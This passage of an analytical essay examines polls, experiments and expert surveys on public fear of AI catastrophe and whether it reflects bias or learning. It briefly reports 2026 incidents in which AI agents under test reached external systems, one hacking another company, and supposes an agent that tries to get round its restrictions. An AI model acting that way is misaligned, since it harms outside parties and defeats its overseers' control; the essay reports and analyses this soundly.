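The availability heuristic can't easily explain this split unless liberals and conservatives remembered different things from three years of AI news. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition can explain it better. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so a conservative who accepts them has to disagree with a leader many conservatives support. But the split doesn't appear in every poll. In the Politico survey, 17 per cent of people on the left and 17 per cent on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),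 a survey from the same week, views did not closely follow party.

General unease about AI was also growing slowly before the summer of 2026. In June, 73 per cent of Americans said they worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68 per cent in 2023, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had become less favourable after improving for two years. Semafor adds that nearly four in ten people in the Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent the year before. We can attribute a rise after the summer to particular events only if it is larger than this slow trend.

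### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents being tested had reached external systems, in one case hacking into another company. Until then, most stories about AI escaping human control had come from fiction or controlled experiments. If people rely on the availability heuristic, these incidents should have increased their fear.

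Reuters and Ipsos asked the same relevant question in August and September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the change is nearly 4 points, so opinion may not have moved. The question was also about AI's effect on society rather than catastrophe, and the first incident was already public in August.

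Many people may not have known about the incidents, and people can't recall an event they never heard of. In July and August, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the hacking before the session. By contrast, 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents in September had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That month a researcher at Anthropic also resigned publicly over the danger of extinction. If fear did rise in September, these warnings may have contributed more than the incidents, which would make the rise closer to an availability cascade.

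The warnings seem to have changed what some people do. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a British poll in which almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut down. One person using AI less does almost nothing to prevent extinction, so some of them may have been reacting to an unpleasant feeling about AI in general, and others may have meant it as a boycott. People often describe their own habits inaccurately, so records of actual use would be better evidence.

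The share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI also rose, from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). But the surveys were almost two years apart, and people had many other reasons for anger, including jobs and data centres.

The latest of these polls dates from October 2026, which is too early to show a decline in concern. After the warnings of 2023, concern took until late 2024 to fall by 10 points. A similar decline this time might not be visible before 2028.

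### How to tell learning from bias

The incidents were evidence of risk, just as a flood is evidence that an area can flood, so even a large increase in fear would not prove that people were biased. The following example shows how much a sensible person might change her mind.

1. Before the summer, a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that companies can't keep advanced AI under control.
2. If they can't, she would expect an incident like the hacking within a year with a probability of 90 per cent. If they can, she would still expect one with a probability of 30 per cent, because accidents happen.
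3. An incident occurs. The chance that companies lack control *and* an incident happens was 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The chance that they have control and one happens anyway was 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27.
4. She should now put the chance that companies lack control at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent.

If she had thought an incident equally likely either way, she should have stayed at 10 per cent. The right amount of change depends on what a person expected beforehand, which pollsters rarely ask. But several patterns would help to distinguish a learner from someone whose fear follows vivid memories:

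- **Fading.** Like the careful homeowner after a flood, the learner should keep her new estimate until she gets further evidence, such as proof that companies have fixed the fault.
- **Earlier knowledge.** A person who already knew that AI systems had misbehaved in tests should change her mind less than a person who didn't.
- **Spillover.** The incidents are evidence about hacking and loss of control, but hardly about unemployment. Johnson and Tversky's newspaper stories raised people's estimates of unrelated dangers too. If worry about jobs rose as much as worry about control, a general bad feeling about AI would be a likely cause.
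- **Vividness.** A filmed reconstruction that contains no new facts should not affect the learner at all.

The Engagious focus groups nearly tested the last of these. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the hacking, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

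This looks like the availability heuristic, but the incident was also new information to most people who heard about it. Among other differences, the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may be why people thought of films. A better test would give half the participants the story and the other half a dry summary of the same facts.

A film can also come easily to mind without making extinction someone's main worry. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press poll story published by WHDH, a truck driver from Minnesota brings up *The Terminator* but says his first concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Engagious's July participants supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may support precautions against AI without much fear of extinction.

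### One hour at Harvard

Experiments with messages can show more directly than polls what changes people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

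About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

The jump of 20 points exaggerates how much people changed their minds. A median can move by a whole range when a few people near the middle do. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience gave the same answer both times. The table shows that people who had heard less about the subject beforehand raised their estimates more, on average. (It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.)

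| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers should change their minds most whether they are learning from arguments that are new to them or simply tend to agree with whoever is speaking. Their confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, although one might have expected an hour of argument about an uncertain technology to leave some of them less sure. Repeating the event with a sceptical speaker such as LeCun would help distinguish these explanations. If newcomers then lowered their estimates just as much and became just as confident, the speaker probably mattered more than the strength of the arguments.

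The study had no control group and did not check whether the change lasted. The speaker co-wrote the study, though the surveys were anonymous. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its starting estimate of 50 per cent is weak evidence of what the public believes. The answer options may also have encouraged high estimates, because five of the seven ranges were above 20 per cent and a single range covered everything below 5 per cent.

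### Choosing between warnings

In a larger test, extinction did badly against other themes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average score, and for most groups it came last or second to last.

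Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. But their test only ranked messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. To explain the result, the researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that don't seem to concern them personally. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not measure any of them.

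The result fits the August focus groups, because there was no real incident to cite in the extinction messages of 2025. It fits less well with the idea that frightening images of doom easily dominate people's thinking about AI, because people preferred warnings about familiar things when they could choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend deliberately using the availability heuristic. They want campaigners to tell vivid stories of harms that AI already causes, "regardless of how common they may be", so that the public demands regulation that would also reduce the catastrophic risks. Kuran and Sunstein would call such campaigners availability entrepreneurs. The regulation might be wise, but the public would be demanding it because of the present harms, and might lose interest once companies had dealt with them.

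Neither these studies nor Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments told different people different odds of an AI catastrophe, so they cannot show whether people neglect its probability. A researcher could adapt the experiment with the electric shock and the $20 penalty by telling some people that forecasters put the risk at 10 per cent and others that they put it at 1 in 10,000, then asking how many years they would delay a new AI system that might help to cure diseases. Two more groups could answer the same question about a large but dull financial loss.

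### What specialists expect

Specialists in AI risk give catastrophe a substantial probability, though by catastrophe they often mean something much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous names, so it removes some of the social pressure that drives a cascade. The informational pressure remains, because the experts can still see what the others think.

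The specialists considered 24 AI risks over five years. They put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of these risks if companies and governments took no further measures. The highest figure in the published ranking of the five most severe risks was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Even with practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

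"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a specialist could give catastrophe a high probability while thinking extinction almost impossible. We also can't add the risks together, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps to design a biological weapon, for example, could count under two of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures.

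The method may have raised the lowest estimates. The specialists divided their probability among five levels of severity, and someone with no firm opinion may put a little probability in each. That would help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. Because the main results are averages for the whole panel, they don't show whether the specialists agreed more by the end.

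The wording of a question can affect AI researchers' estimates too. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares give the median of the 1,321 answers as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, which shows that a minority gave very high figures. The survey asked other researchers for the probability of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome got the higher median, which looks like the conjunction fallacy.

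### Forecasters who talked and still disagreed

If the disagreement came from hasty or emotional thinking, long discussion between the two sides should reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group were specialists on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

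The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected its answer to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them.

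The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed largely about how soon AI could do such damage and whether it would go as far as extinction. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly societies have usually changed and how hard it would be to kill everyone, while the concerned group put more emphasis on arguments about what systems more capable than people could do.

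An earlier tournament, run by the same researchers in 2022, had a similar result. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent and superforecasters at about 0.4 per cent, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems did reach that standard by then. But participants who made better short-term predictions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction, so their record doesn't show which side's extinction forecasts to trust.

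### Does daily contact with the evidence help?

People who know more about AI don't seem to be less worried about it. In the 2024 poll that MarketingProfs describes, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In another YouGov survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, close to the 41 per cent of the public who did. These figures can't show that knowledge causes concern, because worried people may read more about AI, and people are poor judges of how much they know.

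The ten self-described experts at Harvard did not raise their estimates after the talk, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before. This suggests a single speech influences experts less, but the cases they see at work may still mislead them.

Suppose an AI agent tries to get round its restrictions in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary tasks. An engineer who reviews 500 ordinary tasks a year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing an attempt in that year. A safety researcher runs 500 tests meant to provoke such attempts and sees 50. If both judge the agent by what they remember, the engineer will think it harmless and the researcher will think it untrustworthy.

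Both can correct for this, because she knows how she designed the tests and he can read her results. They would still have to decide whether her tests or his ordinary tasks are a better guide to future systems, and the number of cases each remembers can't settle that. Future systems may have more freedom than today's and face situations closer to her tests.
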